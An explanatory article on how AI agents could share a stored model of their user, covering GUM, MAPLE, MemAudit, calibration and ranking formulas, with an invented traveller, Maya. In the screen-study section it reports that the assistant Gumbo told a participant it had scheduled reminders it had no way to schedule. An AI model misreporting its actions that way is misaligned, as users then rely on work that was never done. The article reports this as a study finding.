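# AI agents that share a central model of their user

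## What a personal context model is and why agents would share one

A personal context model is a stored, updatable description of one person's goals, preferences, circumstances and style that several AI agents can consult while they work for that person. An agent that books flights and an agent that answers mail are separate programs with separate instructions, but they need some of the same facts about the person, and a shared model keeps those facts in one place. The need for this has become more pressing now that companies sell personal agents to the public, such as Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* lists memory among the things that separate such agents from chatbots, since the agents build a long-running profile of the user and draw on it during multi-step tasks in the user's mail, files and calendar.

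### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so on its own it can describe how to book a flight but cannot book one. Developers give it tools so that it can do more. A tool is a piece of functionality, such as a flight search or a calendar lookup, that a developer describes to the model and connects to code. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names one tool and supplies its inputs (for a weather tool, the input might be "Paris"). The application runs the matching code. It then sends the output back to the model, and the model returns either an answer or more tool calls. Because the application runs the code, a developer can have it check or refuse a call before running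 it.

A system that repeats that exchange until the task is complete is an agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

The context window limits what the model can draw on at each turn of the loop. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in a single request, including input, output and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Windows have grown large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages and lists several models that accept a million, which is roughly 2,500 pages at the same rate.

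Nothing in that space carries over from one request to the next. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". When a chatbot appears to recall what the user typed earlier, either the application has sent the earlier messages again with the new one, or the provider has stored them and put them back in. Once the user opens a new session, details from the old one are gone unless something outside the model kept them. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a policy brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), compares memory within a session to sticky notes and long-term memory to a filing cabinet.

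An agent called by another agent is in the same position, even in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic describes sub-agents that start with clean context windows, work through tens of thousands of tokens, and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The clean window is meant to keep clutter away from a focused task, but it also leaves out anything the user told the first agent earlier, unless the developer has arranged to pass it on.

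A short list of statements about the user avoids two problems with pasting years of mail and calendar records into every request, even when the model accepts a million tokens. The first is that models recall the contents of the context window less accurately as it fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic reports it in every model, though some degrade less than others. Its post gives no figures, but a company that sells long context windows has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. The second problem is that every agent would read everything in those records. The drawback of a short list is that a person or program has to choose what goes on it.

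### Entries, orchestrators and protocols

Each item on the list is an entry, which consists of one statement about the user, such as "prefers morning flights", and its metadata. The metadata can include provenance, a record of where the entry came from, when, and what evidence supports it. A declared entry is one that the user stated or confirmed. An inferred entry is one that a model concluded from the user's behaviour or data, and it may be wrong. Sampson and Bogen make the same distinction between details that users provide and details that systems infer. People can at least read an entry in plain English, but Sampson and Bogen warn that inference often happens behind the scenes and can compress a person into a long string of numbers that nobody can easily inspect.

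*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system called the general user model, or GUM, which watches a person's screen and writes inferred entries about them in ordinary language, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. After a wedding invitation appears on the screen, GUM can record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with confidence 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. The invitation directly supports the first entry, while the second depends on a guess about what clothes the user owns.

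The orchestrator is the agent the user talks to, and it splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents. A specialist agent has its own instructions and tools for one kind of task, and either the orchestrator or the user can call it. The orchestrator gives the specialist a brief, which is a description of the task plus whatever context the orchestrator includes.

These parts increasingly connect through open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data sources, and a personal context model can sit behind it like any other data source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026),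 reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, though this is a loose measure of use because automated builds download software too. MCP doesn't supply a memory of the user either, since the July 2026 version removed sessions. Every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, and a server that needs continuity has to issue an explicit handle for the model to pass back.

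The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes how agents communicate with each other. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before handing over tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025, the first stable specification followed in March 2026, and the protocol moved to the foundation that August. On Huawei phones, for example, the operating system's assistant can use A2A to give a long-running task to an agent inside an app. MCP and A2A specify how to exchange messages but not what a description of a person should contain, which proposals such as the Human Context Protocol try to define.

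### An invented example: Maya's trip

In this invented example, Maya asks her orchestrator to arrange a trip to a friend's wedding. The orchestrator can call software agents for travel, mail and calendar. Her personal context model holds five entries.

| Entry | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Travel budget of $600 | Declared |
| Prefers morning flights | Inferred, confidence 0.6 |
| Has epilepsy | Declared |
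| Writes short emails without greetings | Inferred, confidence 0.8 |
| Is saving for a house deposit | Declared |

Without the model, the travel agent would receive only a destination and dates. It might propose a comfortable $900 itinerary, and Maya would have to explain her limit, then explain it again on the next trip. The orchestrator can avoid this by using the model to include her $600 limit in the brief from the start.

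The budget is the only entry that is easy to apply. If the confidence scores are accurate, an entry at 0.6 is wrong four times in ten, and Maya's past morning flights may only reflect what her employer booked. Her curt email style may come from messages to colleagues, in which case a mail agent that uses it with the wedding couple will send a chilly reply to a warm invitation. Her epilepsy could affect the choice of flight, because an overnight connection means less sleep and lack of sleep can trigger seizures in some people, but nobody at the hotel needs to know the diagnosis. The house deposit is even harder to apply, because it might mean that the travel agent should look for a $300 fare even though the budget allows twice that, or Maya may have already accounted for the deposit when she set the budget.

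### Earlier attempts

For nearly forty years, people have hoped for a computer with a working picture of its user. In 1987 Apple showed Knowledge Navigator, a video in which an agent called Phil does research and manages a calendar, though there was no system behind it. The software developer Willison (2024) noted in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* that Apple made it for chief executive John Sculley's keynote at a higher-education conference. In Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*, its makers recall that they finished the video in six weeks and that it had nothing to do with Apple's product strategy.

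Mark Weiser's 1991 essay *The Computer for the 21st Century* set out ubiquitous computing, a research programme in which computers recede into the surroundings and respond to what people are doing. Its central scenario opens with an alarm clock that senses its owner is about to wake and offers coffee. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the follow-up work stayed narrow because engineers typically relied on custom sensors such as cameras and microphones, and each application needed its own machine-learning pipeline to turn the signals into a decision.

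In the 1990s, Pattie Maes's interface agents learned a user's preferences and acted before the user asked, for example by recommending a film. But each new agent needed its own dataset and a hand-crafted learning objective, so a model of someone's taste in films couldn't help with their email. Researchers in context-aware computing came closer to a shared store, because they wanted a common interface that any application could query for the user's circumstances. However, their toolkits tied that interface to fixed data structures and specialised sensors, and developers had to build another pipeline by hand for each new kind of sensor.

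Other researchers worked on how agents could exchange information. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, points to the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency launched around 1990, and to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which began issuing communication standards in 1996. Botti complains that the current enthusiasm for "agentic" AI is reinventing the wheel, and the complaint is fair when it comes to coordination between agents. But the older approach required a formal language to represent knowledge and an ontology (an agreed vocabulary of concepts) before two agents from different developers could exchange a fact about anyone.

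Solid, a later project led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started from the idea that people should own their data. A person keeps their data in a pod, a personal online store, and gives applications permission to read parts of it. Few people adopted pods. Pods also store records without interpreting them. A pod can hold two years of flight bookings, but another program has to infer from them that the person prefers morning flights.

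Language models can do that last step with almost any input. The GUM paper describes how its first author exported workout logs and step counts, saved them as plain text files and fed them in with no further preparation. The software inferred, at confidence 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. Because this conclusion is an ordinary sentence, any other agent built on a language model can use it without a shared ontology. Those agents can also call tools, so they can use it when making a booking or writing an email as well as when making a recommendation.

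Shaikh and colleagues are promoting a replacement for the older systems, so their account of what those systems lacked is not neutral. It is convincing about the engineering but much less convincing as a promise of accuracy, because a sprained ankle would have produced the same workout logs.

### The arguments for and against sharing

One reason to share is to spare the user from explaining the same things to each agent. In a small demonstration by Shaikh and colleagues, the first author asked a standard language model, Llama 3.3 70B, whether now was a good time for a film, a few hours before a paper deadline. It agreed and listed films unrelated to the author's interests. With entries from the GUM added to the same question, it took the deadline and the unresolved comments on the draft into account. When the researchers removed everything about the deadline from the GUM, the model recommended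 films again, this time relevant ones, so the change in behaviour can be traced to particular entries. The example involves one person, an author of the paper, and a question chosen to make the point. But a film agent with a private memory could not have taken the deadline into account, because it was never part of any conversation about films.

A shared model also keeps agents consistent. If Maya lowers her travel budget to $500, she only has to update the shared model once. If three agents each kept their own notes, she would have to update all three, and any agent she forgot would keep spending up to the old limit.

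The same property works against her when the entry is wrong. If she does not like mornings, the travel agent still books the early flight, the calendar agent clears the evening before, and the mail agent tells her friend when to expect her. The error can also reinforce itself. An agent's addition or change to the personal context model after a task is called a write-back. If the travel agent writes back "took a morning flight", it adds evidence for the preference, even though it chose that flight because of the entry. Agents with separate memories also make mistakes, but each mistake stays with one agent.

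Keeping a user's context in one store means that a single breach can expose all of it. Hindustan Times, citing The Information, reports that an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated virtual machine, which contained emails and files. A personal context model is far smaller than a mailbox but may be just as revealing. A thief who read Maya's five lines would learn about her health, finances and writing style, and knowing her style would make her easier to impersonate.

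Another risk is capture, in which whoever runs the store uses it for their own ends. Sampson and Bogen expect developers to seek increasingly sensitive information as they personalise their products, and they urge scrutiny of how those products make money. A company that holds the one description that all of a person's agents depend on could bias what the agents recommend, or make it hard to leave. Some companies are already in a similar position because they hold the memories that their AI products keep about users.

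These objections are strongest against a store that every agent can read in full and any agent can change, but agents can share a model without that much access. Maya's mail agent could receive the entry about her writing style but never the one about epilepsy, and an agent could ask her about a low-confidence entry instead of making a purchase based on it. Whether such a compromise works depends on things researchers can measure: how often inferred entries are right, whether agents apply an entry only where it is relevant, and whether limits on reading still work when an agent has a plausible excuse to ask for more. It also depends on who holds the model, and on whether Maya can find and correct a wrong entry before an agent spends her money because of it.

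## How the model of the user is built and kept current

The user can type entries into a personal context model, an agent can extract them from past conversations, or software can infer them from what appears on the user's screen. Typing takes the user the most effort but involves the least guesswork. If Maya enters a $600 travel budget, the number is right on the day she types it. If a system instead gets $600 by averaging her last three bookings, the number may only reflect what flights cost that year.

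### Entries the user writes

A personal profile could be a file like those programmers already keep for coding agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview of memory techniques, *Agent memory*, describes AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to build and test a project, and CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A personal profile would contain preferences such as "never book overnight connections" instead of build commands. The user could read the whole file, change a line, and move it to another company's agent.

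But according to AAIF, these files collect old decisions, duplicated facts and speculative conclusions until they are hard to trust, even if they are still readable. Claude Code can also add its own notes about patterns and corrections it comes across. If those notes sit unmarked among the user's instructions, agents may treat a guess as an instruction. Labeling each entry as declared or inferred helps, as long as agents take the labels into account.

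A profile also contains only what its owner thought to include. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that people often struggle to put their needs into words even when asked. Maya would probably list her budget, but few people would think to mention that they leave greetings out of their emails.

### Entries extracted from conversations

An agent can spare the user some of that work by going through old conversations. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026) describes a system with separate components for memory, learning and personalisation. The memory component stores and retrieves entries. The learning component reads conversations and selects what to store. When the user asks something, the personalisation component fetches the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. The components are separate partly for speed, because fetching entries adds 15 to 70 milliseconds to a reply,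 while learning takes minutes to hours and runs in the background, for example after a session ends. The system processes a thumbs-down right away so that it doesn't repeat a bad mistake.

The learning component gives a language model the user's message, the assistant's reply and any feedback, and prompts it to extract facts, preferences and habits, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In Piskala's example, a user says they are a data scientist at a biotech company and asks for code examples in Python. The model returns the job and the employer with a confidence of 0.95 and the preference for Python with 0.90.

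That example is easy because the user said all of it. Piskala also describes an engineer who keeps skipping introductions, which could mean she likes directness or was short of time. ChatGPT's memories seem to stay fairly close to what people type. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT memories, found that on average 84% of them overlapped directly with the user's text, although ChatGPT sometimes extrapolated. But a memory can repeat the user's words and still mislead, since someone who requests Python for one prototype may use another language for everything else.

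Piskala tested MAPLE on 150 invented people, each with five traits such as being vegetarian or owning a dog. The language model Claude 3 Haiku wrote ten messages for each person. The first eight mentioned the traits in passing, and the last two were questions about something unrelated, such as redecorating a living room. Haiku then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they used the traits. MAPLE averaged 4.78, compared with 4.17 for a version with no memory.

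This is weak evidence for the three-part design. The comparison system had no memory at all, so the result only suggests that knowing about the user helps, and pasting in the eight earlier messages might have helped just as much. The judge also seems lenient, since it credited the comparison system with using 45% of the relevant traits, although that system had never seen the messages that revealed them. The sample size is odd too. Two test questions for each of 150 people should give 300 scores per system, but the 74.5 degrees of freedom in Piskala's significance test are possible only if at least one system had 75 scores or fewer.

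Piskala acknowledges that a Claude model may favour answers from another Claude model and calls for human evaluation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives another reason for human evaluation, having found that automatic evaluators favoured answers based on memory more often than real users did. One evaluator, Skywork-Reward-V2, matched the user's choice only 52.9% of the time when given the user's memories.

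### How GUM infers entries from the screen

The general user model (GUM) of Shaikh and colleagues collects information without the user having to tell an agent anything. It takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that handles images, turns the screenshots into text that lists the open applications, transcribes what is visible and describes what the user did over up to ten frames. A second program collects notifications.

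GUM then audits the observation to decide whether to keep it. The audit relies on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. The audit retrieves existing entries related to the observation and assesses what kind of information the user is disclosing, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether to allow the disclosure. For example, if GUM already has an entry recording that a professor discusses money only with his spouse, the audit should block an observation of him typing a banking password but allow one of an email about a conference.

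For each observation that passes, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) writes its reasoning, then an entry, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which GUM converts to a number between 0 and 1. GUM uses this score instead of the probabilities the model assigns to its own words because those tend to be too high. The prompt tells the model to be conservative, since an application may be on the screen without the user paying much attention to it.

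GUM next searches for older entries on the same subject, and a language model labels each one as practically identical, similar or unrelated. If an older entry is related, the model receives both entries and their supporting evidence, then writes a revised version. The paper includes an example of a revised entry about its first author.

| What GUM observed | Entry | Confidence (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
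| The user switched between a recipe video and a draft | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 |
| The user sent recipes during a meeting | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 |
| Both of the above | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 |

Two sightings don't justify complete confidence in the habit, even though the first author admits to it. If each sighting were independent evidence that raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the two together would raise it to about 0.69 (odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1). The revised entry is also broader than either original, because "regularly" covers days that GUM never observed. Nothing in the design prevents such a jump in confidence, since the language model writes the new score without calculating it from the old ones.

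Revision can also lower confidence, especially when new evidence contradicts an old entry. When an entry's confidence falls to zero, GUM keeps it on record so that the user can see it, but leaves it out of query results by default.

### The email study

To test whether GUM's entries were accurate, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly through their own institution. The participants' median age was 26, and 17 had a degree. Each person exported the last 200 emails from their Gmail primary inbox, and GUM processed them in order. Each participant then judged 30 entries as accurate or inaccurate, ten from each of three versions of the system. The first was the full GUM. The second lacked retrieval, so it revised new entries against a sliding window of past entries instead of searching for related ones. The third wrote entries from the current email alone, without revision or confidence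 scores.

Agents need to know which entries to rely on, so the confidence assigned to each entry matters as well as its accuracy. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of entries with a confidence of 0.6 are true. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a true entry counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Maya says that "prefers morning flights" (confidence 0.6) is false and "writes short emails without greetings" (0.8) is true. The squared gaps are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the Brier score is their average, 0.20.

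Lower scores are better, but a score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. A system that gave every entry a confidence of 0.5 would always score 0.25. One that gave every entry a confidence equal to its average accuracy, *p*, would score *p*(1 − *p*). The fourth column below adds this second benchmark to the published results. The last row comes from a later study, in which GUM monitored people's screens.

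| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if every entry got the average | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full GUM, email | 76.15% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 61.8% |
| No retrieval, email | 73.28% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 46.3% |
| No retrieval or revision, email | 74.41% | no scores | not applicable | 42.0% |
| Full GUM, screen | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 | not compared |

The differences in accuracy are well within the margins of error. This makes sense, because a capable language model can read one email and write something true about its recipient without looking anything up. Retrieval and revision matter more for deciding how confident to be in an entry, which depends on the other emails. Related emails often arrive far apart, so the version without retrieval was probably adjusting its confidence based on whatever else was in the window. It scored worse than it would have by giving every entry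 a confidence of 0.5.

The full GUM did much better than that, and the researchers call it well calibrated. But its result of 0.17 is barely better than the benchmark in the fourth column, which gives every entry a confidence of 0.76. GUM's confidence scores were somewhat informative, since participants rated every entry with a confidence of 10 as accurate. But GUM was underconfident about the rest, which seems to have offset most of this advantage. A developer could probably correct much of the underconfidence by adjusting the scores after users had judged a few hundred entries.

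Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence to overconfidence, and they are right for an agent that spends money. If 80% of the entries given a confidence of 0.6 are true, Maya's travel agent asks her some unnecessary questions, but if only 40% are true, it books flights she doesn't want.

The version without revision produced no confidence scores, so nobody knows how good the model's first guesses were. Revision with retrieval clearly beats revision without it, but it may or may not beat leaving the original scores alone. The researchers picked the entries behind the 76% figure to cover a range of confidence levels, so the accuracy of everything GUM wrote could be higher or lower.

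Participants did prefer the full system when they compared the versions directly. Its entries won 61.8% of the comparisons, a statistically significant lead over both other versions. Those two did not differ significantly from each other.

### What got past the audit

The same 18 people tested the privacy audit. Shaikh and colleagues asked them to skip any entry that violated their privacy preferences, and the participants flagged 7 of the 180 entries from the full GUM, or about 4%. At that rate, a store of 500 entries would contain around 19 that its owner didn't want there.

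Two participants accounted for five of the seven violations. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. The other had three violations and complained about an entry that GUM had based on a phishing email. Neither problem is much like the banking password the audit was designed to catch. The friends hadn't consented, and an audit based on what the user would want to disclose isn't well suited to protecting them.

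The test counted only what got past the audit, so it didn't measure how often the audit blocked something harmless and useful. The study also had no version with the audit switched off, so the low number may be due to the audit or may just mean that most email in a primary inbox is fairly harmless.

A participant in the screen study found a more basic flaw in the audit, which had let GUM save inferences on sensitive topics because the participant had already discussed them with other people. But telling a friend about something is different from wanting software to record it, and contextual integrity is supposed to capture that difference. The participant thought that GUM's standards should be stricter than a person's behaviour implies, and that users should be able to check the audit itself.

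### Five people for five days

In the screen study, GUM ran on five people's computers for five days. It only observed on the first day. Over the next four days, an assistant called Gumbo used the entries to make suggestions and, where it could, carry them out. Participants rated 79% of the sampled entries as accurate, plus or minus 7 percentage points.

The researchers also describe these entries as calibrated, but the Brier score of 0.28 (lower is better) doesn't support this. Giving every entry a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and giving every entry 0.79 would have scored 0.17. With a margin of error of 0.04 either way, GUM may have matched the first score, but not the second. The errors again came from underconfidence, and a confidence of 0.45 on every entry would have scored about the same as GUM did. This caution is fairly safe, but an agent that relied on the confidence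 scores would treat many sound entries as about equally likely to be right or wrong.

Some of the entries were still useful. Gumbo drew up a moving plan for one participant that accounted for the budget, the roommate and the move-in date, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. GUM had recorded that another participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered honeymoon ideas without rewriting the schedule. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent, and about a fifth as on the right track but badly carried out. Gumbo told one person that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do.

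Every participant knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one said he would never have installed the software otherwise. The ethics board had capped the study at five people, which was reasonable for software that records everything on a screen. But people who know the researchers may give generous ratings, and people who would refuse to install the software might have very different things on their computers, including different private information. Shaikh and colleagues expect the results to apply most strongly to technical users familiar with AI.

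Small studies like these can show that the method works on real, messy data. The email study can also compare versions of GUM, because each participant judged all three. Neither study can establish how often GUM makes a rare and serious mistake. For example, every entry with a confidence of 10 was correct. But if the 180 entries from the full GUM were spread evenly over the ten levels, only 18 would have had that score, and 18 correct entries out of 18 are compatible with a true error rate of about 15%.

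### True but not worth storing

The researchers point out that a system could score well on accuracy by writing that the user is using their computer. So they had participants compare the versions directly, but a comparison only shows which entries are better, not whether any are good. One participant, for example, marked as correct an entry describing them as aware that investing can lose money, which is true of almost any investor.

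A stricter test would ask a language model to guess things about the user without showing it any of their data. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) includes such a check, with 1,000 questions about people's preferences. Very few guesses passed. Those that did mostly concerned emotional support, where a sympathetic default happened to be right, or preferences that fit a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini correctly guessed preferences that ran against the stereotype only 1.2% of the time. Those preferences are the most worth storing, and nobody knows what share of GUM's accurate entries were of that sort. GUM's participants were mostly young graduates from one institution, so a model could have guessed quite a lot about them.

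Zhao and colleagues recorded the screens of nine new people for at least four days, then had them rate GUM's entries about them on a scale from −3 to 3. The participants rated the entries 1.72 for accuracy but −0.37 for revealing something important about who they are. This is useful evidence of GUM's accuracy, but it isn't fully independent because two of GUM's authors also worked on this study.

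Zhao and colleagues built an alternative that infers motives. It groups observations from a single day, including ones that seem unrelated, and asks a language model what might explain them. It then repeats the process across days to see which explanations recur. The same nine people rated its conclusions much higher for depth (1.17) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30). The drop in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but nine participants are too few to support the researchers' claim that the added depth didn't reduce accuracy. A real loss of accuracy is at least as plausible, because a guess about why someone does something can be wrong in more ways than a record of what they did.

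An entry can also be accurate, informative and unwelcome. GUM inferred that one participant in the screen study was unhappy with their job, and the participant marked this correct. Another participant wanted entries about their abilities hidden even if they were true. Such an entry could help an agent do its work better, but it would embarrass the user if an employer saw it.

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that lets the user supply part of the interpretation. Tempo starts with twelve questions about the person's roles, routines and sources of stress. It then watches the screen and groups what it sees into actions, activities and long-term goals, which the user can edit. For example, a user might change Tempo's description of a goal from moving to a cheaper city to building a stable home for a growing family, and Tempo must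 follow that edit in later rounds. After a week, 14 participants rated 80% of its goals as at least somewhat accurate. Including what users had written about themselves improved the quality of individual goals. This supports combining declared and inferred entries, at least for goals, where the same behaviour can have several explanations and only the user knows which is right.

### What the model misses

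All of these studies measure whether the entries a system wrote are true, but none measures how much it failed to write down. A store could contain only accurate entries and still omit the user's epilepsy. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions with 50 simulated users, each given 31 hidden facts covering skills, knowledge, past events, personality and how the person likes to be helped. The simulated users then asked an agent for help with tasks that gave each fact a chance to come up without naming it. One user asked whether to pay off a loan early and, over several messages, revealed a strong reluctance to run down emergency savings. Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what the agent had stored, and another model graded the attempts from 0 to 1.

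Three of the memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 when the reconstructing model could read everything they had stored. One kept every message word for word, and it did at least as well as the two that extracted facts or wrote notes. When the model could see only the five items that each system's own search returned, the scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the system that wrote notes did best. A fourth system had stored more text than would fit in the model's context window.

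Users had mentioned most of the missing facts. Automatic checks found that about a third of the facts that had come up in conversation could not be recovered even from the full store. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers confirmed that the fact had come up in only 22 of the 30 such cases they examined. Preferences about how to be helped were the easiest to recover, at around 0.76, because people state them outright when they ask for shorter answers or a blunter tone. One-off events were the hardest, at 0.42 to 0.45. The systems often kept the event but lost what it had led to. Maya's agents might remember that she once missed a connection in Denver but not that she has refused short layovers ever since.

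Simulated users are tidier than real ones, and language models did nearly all of the grading, so the exact figures may not carry over to real people. But a company might not notice the problem, because the agents in the study completed more than 99.8% of the tasks with or without memory.

### Entries that go out of date

An entry about the user can become out of date after a system writes it. GUM gives each entry a decay score, so that "is eating ice cream" drops in search rankings sooner than "is a PhD student". The paper uses 1.0 for an entry that barely decays, but its ranking formula makes entries with higher scores drop faster, so anyone reimplementing GUM would need to check which way the scale runs. *Deep Personalization* (2026) stores recent observations and the user's reactions to them separately from broader summaries, which may describe an earlier task. An agent that sees both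 can distinguish the user's current activity from last week's.

Neither method helps much when a system has watched someone during an unusual week. One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues was on spring break, and she said that several of the system's conclusions about her described who she was at that moment rather than how she sees herself. More observation would probably have corrected them, but until then an agent would have used her behavior on holiday to plan her term.

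The hardest changes to catch are the ones the user never states directly. If Maya says she has started working night shifts, the entry "prefers morning flights" may no longer be true, even though she didn't mention flying. AAIF describes a benchmark called STALE that tests this with 400 scenarios in which later evidence undermines a stored entry without directly contradicting it. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. In the test, models could also recognise that an entry was out of date and still fail to act on the change.

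## How an agent queries the model

A language model can use an entry about the user, however accurate and up to date, only if it is in the current request. A developer can put the whole profile in every prompt, have software search for a few relevant entries before the agent starts work, or give the agent a search tool to use as it goes. An agent given the whole profile only has to recognise which entries matter, whereas a search requires the software or the agent to come up with the right query before the agent has seen the entry.

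### The whole profile in every prompt

The simplest method is to copy the profile into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends ahead of the user's message. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that sorts agent capabilities into tiers, makes this its first tier of personalisation. In its examples, one agent sets a program's language, theme and font size from a user profile, and a coding agent follows the indentation and naming rules in a configuration file. The method suits settings like these because they are few and nearly always apply.

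The agent sends no query and receives every entry. Maya's five entries would take up fewer than 100 tokens and cost almost nothing. A profile of 500 entries, at 20 tokens each, would take up 10,000 tokens. The agent has to resend the profile with each request to the language model, so if it made 30 requests while booking a flight, it would send 300,000 tokens of profile. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the text still takes up the same space in the context window.

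An agent that receives the whole profile doesn't miss any entries. The travel agent learns that Maya has epilepsy even if nobody thought to ask, although it still has to connect this with an overnight layover. The memory systems in MemAudit also scored higher with their full stores than with search results, so length is little reason to search a profile of a page or two. Privacy is a better reason, because sending the whole profile gives Maya's diagnosis to every agent she connects, including her mail agent.

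### Automatic retrieval

Software can instead turn the user's message into a search and add the best results, perhaps three to ten entries, to the prompt. The agent doesn't receive the rest. The prompt grows by only a few lines, and fetching them takes a fraction of a second.

Shaikh and colleagues demonstrated how GUM can help a chatbot answer a vague request. While writing the GUM paper, the first author asked for help with "this section". Without more context, a chatbot could only ask which section that was. GUM had recorded that the author was working on the section about applications, had recently read an essay by Weiser, and had an adviser who had mentioned interface agents. With those entries, the chatbot could suggest how to connect these details and draft a paragraph.

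Retrieval fails when the useful entry doesn't resemble the request. In another demonstration, the researchers asked a language model to pick out the author's important notifications during the same deadline. On its own, the model let everything through, including a startup's job advert. With four entries from GUM, it let through only a reminder about conference registration. One of the four entries recorded that the author was happy as a PhD student. That entry is a good reason to hold back a job advert, but a search for "job opportunity" would not find it.

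### How GUM ranks entries

A developer can query GUM from the command line, from Python code or through MCP, according to the project's documentation site, General User Models. GUM first ranks entries with BM25, a formula that *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) traces to research from the 1970s and 1980s. BM25 scores an entry higher when it contains more of the query's words, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for the entry's length.

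GUM then marks down older entries. If *r* is the BM25 score, the adjusted score is

*r* × exp(−*a* · *k* · age)

where age is in days, *k* is 2, and *a* is a decay score that a language model assigned to the entry. After one day, an entry with *a* = 0.1 keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its score. An entry with *a* = 1.0 keeps exp(−2), or 14%.

| Decay score | Share kept after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
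| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 82% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.02% | practically none |
| 1.0 | 14% | practically none | practically none |

A lasting fact therefore needs a low decay score, but the paper's prose gives "is a Ph.D. student" a 1.0. Under the formula, that entry would lose 86% of its score by the next day, while "is debugging a memory leak", with a decay score of 0.6, would lose 70%.

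Other parts of the paper conflict on this. In the ice cream example, the revised entry about a regular habit has a decay score of 1 out of 10, lower than the scores of the entries it was made from (4 and 2), which fits the formula. But in the prompt that rates Gumbo's suggestions, a score of 10 means a suggestion stays useful for a long time.

The documentation of the released code doesn't confirm that the program follows the published formula, which requires low decay scores for lasting facts. General User Models' *Models API Reference* lists decay as an optional integer without giving the direction of the scale. The query function in General User Models' *Core API Reference* passes the search to a second function, `search_propositions_bm25`, where the program would have to apply any decay. A developer should check that function and the prompt that produces the scores, since even a correct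 formula would rank lasting facts too low if the prompt told the model to give them high scores. The developer should also check that the program divides the stored integer by ten. If it used a stored 1 directly, even the most durable entry would keep only 14% of its score after a day.

The formula lowers the scores of lasting facts too quickly, even with the scale the right way round. At *a* = 0.1, the lowest score if GUM divides its ten-point scale by ten, an entry loses half its score every three and a half days. To keep half after a year, *a* would have to be about 0.001. Maya's epilepsy will be as relevant in a month as it is today, but at *a* = 0.1 its score would have fallen by 99.8%. The entry could still come up if nothing newer matched the query. Regular revision might also keep its score up if GUM counts age from the latest revision, but health conditions and budgets may go months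 without appearing on a screen. The paper describes an option to switch off decay for a query, which seems the right default for declared entries.

The last part of the ranking keeps GUM from returning the same fact several times. It picks entries one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

0.5 × adjusted score − 0.5 × similarity

where similarity compares the wording of the candidate with the closest entry already chosen. Suppose "prefers morning flights" has an adjusted score of 0.9 and GUM picks it first. "Usually flies before nine" scores 0.85 but has a similarity of 0.8 to the first pick, so its value is 0.425 − 0.4 = 0.025. "Travel budget of $600" scores only 0.5, but its similarity is 0.1, which gives it 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 and the second place.

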